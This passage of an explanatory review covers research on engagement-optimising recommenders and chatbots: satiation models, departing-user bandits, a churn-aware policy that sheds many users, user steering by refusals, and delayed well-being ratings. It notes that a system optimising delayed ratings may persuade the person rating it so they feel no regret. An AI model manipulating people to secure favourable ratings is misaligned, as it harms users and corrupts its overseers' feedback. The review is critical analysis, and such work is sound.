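Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $m$ is the number of past rounds that matter, and a negative $\kappa$ produces satiation. Suppose $\kappa = -1$, the two features are rock and pop, and a listener's taste is 0.8 for rock and 0 for pop. Playing one rock song lowers the reward of the next rock song from 0.8 to 0.4. Playing a song that is equal parts rock and pop lowers it only to 0.6.

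Sharing satiation across items helps only if the items people tire of together are also the ones that are bad for them. A celebrity quarrel, a gambling stream and a health scare might all have low reflective value, yet boredom with one may do little to reduce a viewer's interest in the others. A planner with a model of these overlaps would rotate among the three. To prevent this, the designer would have to group items by reflective value, but engagement data only show which items people tire of together.

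If $\kappa$ is positive, exposure to rock makes rock and similar music more rewarding. Clerici and colleagues show that in this case, when all directions start out equal, an item that is optimal now is still optimal after the system plays it, so the best plan is to keep repeating it.

Better learning algorithms don't change this. Clerici and colleagues learn a whole block of choices at a time. *Bellman-Centric Learning* (2026) treats the most recent choices as a known state, so the learner only has to estimate one list of numbers that governs the rewards. Lower regret means getting closer to the plan with the most engagement. In the example with three separate versions of Y, that is the plan without X.

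### Users who can leave

*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) introduced *departing bandits*, in which a user who doesn't click on a recommendation may leave for good. The system's reward is the number of clicks before she leaves, so it has an incentive not to drive her away.

If a user clicks on each recommendation with probability $p$ and leaves the first time she doesn't click, her expected number of clicks is $p/(1-p)$, which is 4 for $p = 0.8$ and 19 for $p = 0.95$. The threat of exit therefore greatly favours items that users rarely turn down. If a user clicks on gossip 95% of the time and regrets it, and clicks on documentaries 80% of the time and is glad of it, a system that maximises expected clicks should show gossip. Ben-Porat and colleagues note that the model is the same if the reward is the user's own utility,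 defined as her number of clicks. That definition treats engagement and reflective value as the same thing.

The possibility that users will leave can even lead a system to drive people away. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback*, study users who leave after a single dislike. Their example has two equally common types of user, which the system can't tell apart at the start.

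| | Chance that type 1 likes it | Chance that type 2 likes it | Average likes per user if the system always recommends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 95% | 10% | 9.56 |
| Category 2 | 79% | 81% | 4.01 |

The greedy policy always recommends category 2. The optimal policy always recommends category 1, and 90% of type 2 users leave after the first recommendation. Type 2 users give 0.11 likes on average under the optimal policy and 4.26 under the greedy one, while type 1 users give 19 and 3.76. Keinan and Ben-Porat call the average number of likes social welfare, and the optimal policy scores higher on that measure even though it loses nearly half the users.

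Keinan and Ben-Porat also prove that, for a broad class of cases, the optimal policy in this model recommends the same category forever after a finite number of rounds. Users in the model never get bored, so a model of both boredom and exit would be closer to real services.

There is little live evidence on how well planning for users' departure helps systems retain them. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) tested a small ranking boost on a job-matching platform for users who seemed likely to leave because they had few matches. Fewer users left, but the difference was statistically inconclusive.

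Staying with a service is also weak evidence that it is good for someone. In an experiment with over 35,000 people, those who deactivated Facebook or Instagram for six weeks reported better emotional well-being. The effects were small, about 15% and 22% as large as that of the average psychological intervention, but they imply that at least some people who would otherwise have stayed were better off away. For exit to protect users, the system would need data on how they would fare without it, and its logs end when they leave.

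### Users who steer the system

A user who stays can still influence the system by refusing some of what it offers. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead the user has to look for this to be worthwhile. In the model, the user's reflective side decides whether to open an item, her impulsive side decides how long she spends on it, and the system maximises the time she spends.

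Suppose item A holds a user's attention for twice as long as item B, but she values B more. If she always opens both, the system gets more time from A and keeps offering it. If she always opens B but opens A less than half the time, A yields less time than B on average, and a system that has learned her strategy will offer B instead.

Each refusal costs her the value she would have got from A. When the system's default favours A strongly because other users prefer it, Shirali proves that she will refuse only if her horizon, measured in interactions, is longer than

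$$\frac{r_B}{r_B - r_A},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the values of the two items to her. If B is worth 1 and A is worth 0.8, she has to look more than 5 interactions ahead. If A is worth 0.95, she has to look more than 20 ahead. A user with a shorter horizon opens A every time, so the system never has a reason to offer B. The burden is heaviest for content that is nearly as good as the alternative. If A were worth nothing, like the celebrity quarrels, refusing it would cost her nothing.

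Steering is easier if the user can signal disapproval with little effort, such as by pressing a button, because she can then show that she doesn't want A while still opening it sometimes. If each press lowers her payoff by 0.1 and the same items are worth 1 and 0.8, the horizon she needs falls from 5 interactions to 3.5.

The model assumes that the user knows how much she values each item and that the system knows how its users behave. The first assumption is doubtful for the people who most need protection. Allcott and colleagues found evidence that people pay little attention to habit formation and are partly unaware of their self-control problems. A person who underestimates how much today's clicks affect tomorrow's feed will look too few steps ahead.

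Few people use the controls they have. At most of the platforms that Cunningham and colleagues consulted, no more than a few percent of users adjust their ranking, apart from choosing whom to follow. Defaults matter much more. Meta found that only 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

Even so, feedback from a few active users can help the rest. Facebook trained a model to predict dislikes from rare negative feedback, such as clicking the cross in the corner of a post, and used it to rank posts for everyone. The share of posts that people called worth their time rose by 3.3%. But organised groups can also use such buttons to bury content they oppose.

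Steering can also fail if the system treats a refusal as boredom, as with the user who clicks less when her opinions change. The system needs data on why she refused, and a button can provide this only if its label is specific enough and people press it.

### Rewards measured after delay or reflection

A more direct remedy is to include reflective value in the reward. In the example with three versions of Y, suppose the reward is an item's engagement plus $w$ times its reflective value. When $w$ is at least 0.5, even a fresh Y has no higher a reward than X, so showing X every time is optimal however many versions of Y there are. Average engagement falls from 1.357 to 1, so the operator must be willing to lose about a quarter of it.

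The operator also has to measure reflective value. The most common method is to ask people about single items, such as whether a post was worth their time. Only a small sample of people are asked, so platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. Answers below 4 on a 5-point scale are also rare, so good and mediocre items get similar scores. If the measured difference between X and Y were 0.1 instead of 1, $w$ would have to be 5 to have the same effect.

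Even weak signals can be useful. When Facebook included predicted answers to the "worth your time" question in its ranking of political posts, views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days. Broad measures such as well-being are less useful for adjusting a system. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically change well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, too little for most experiments to detect.

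These surveys usually ask people while they are still using the service, before they have seen any consequences. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked people to rate chatbot answers immediately and again later. A browser extension requested the second rating when the person opened an email that seemed related to the conversation, a sign that she might have acted on the advice. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave 71 pairs of ratings, with the two ratings in a pair about 44 hours apart on average.

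| Rating | Went up | Went down | Average change on a 5-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |

One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's description of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the employer had repealed it. Of the five qualities tested, only trust showed a statistically significant fall ($p = 0.045$), and it would not be significant after correcting for the five tests. (All 29 changes in clarity were downward, yet $p$ was 0.068, so the test presumably compared participants rather than individual ratings.) The study shows that this kind of measurement is possible, but most of the conversations were about homework, so it gives little idea of how immediate and later ratings differ for advice about a person's life.

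Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one chatbot mode that they optimise for long-term well-being. They suggest measuring outcomes such as regret and progress towards the user's goals, and they describe three ways of training on them, from cheapest to most expensive:

- Reward features of single replies that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone to see another person's point of view.
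- Train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out, and use its predictions as rewards along the way.
- Compare whole conversations by how people felt about them later.

Anderson and colleagues discuss several objections, including that delayed outcomes are sparse and noisy. If a user regrets a decision a month later, the system can't easily tell which of hundreds of replies contributed to it, or whether any did. The easily measured features avoid this problem only if researchers first show that these features predict outcomes people care about. Another objection is privacy, because following up on people's decisions means collecting data about their lives. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already optimise for engagement, which also affects people in the long run, and that follow-ups can be voluntary and minimal.

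The third objection is paternalism. A system that optimises for well-being has to use some idea of well-being, and may push people towards it. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose how much the chatbot challenges them, have it explain its disagreements briefly, and allow users to overrule it.

A delay also gives the system more time to influence the person giving the rating. Someone the system has persuaded may feel no regret, which is the weakness of final reward in the DR-MDP. A later rating therefore helps when the person gets new evidence in the meantime, as happened with the workplace policy, but may do harm when the delay mainly brings more exposure. The system can't distinguish these cases using engagement data alone, so it would also need to know what the person learned in the meantime and from whom.

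Because the mode would be voluntary, its effect also depends on who turns it on. If people adopted it at the rate they chose to hide like counts (0.72%), few would use it, and those who did might be the people who already look furthest ahead.
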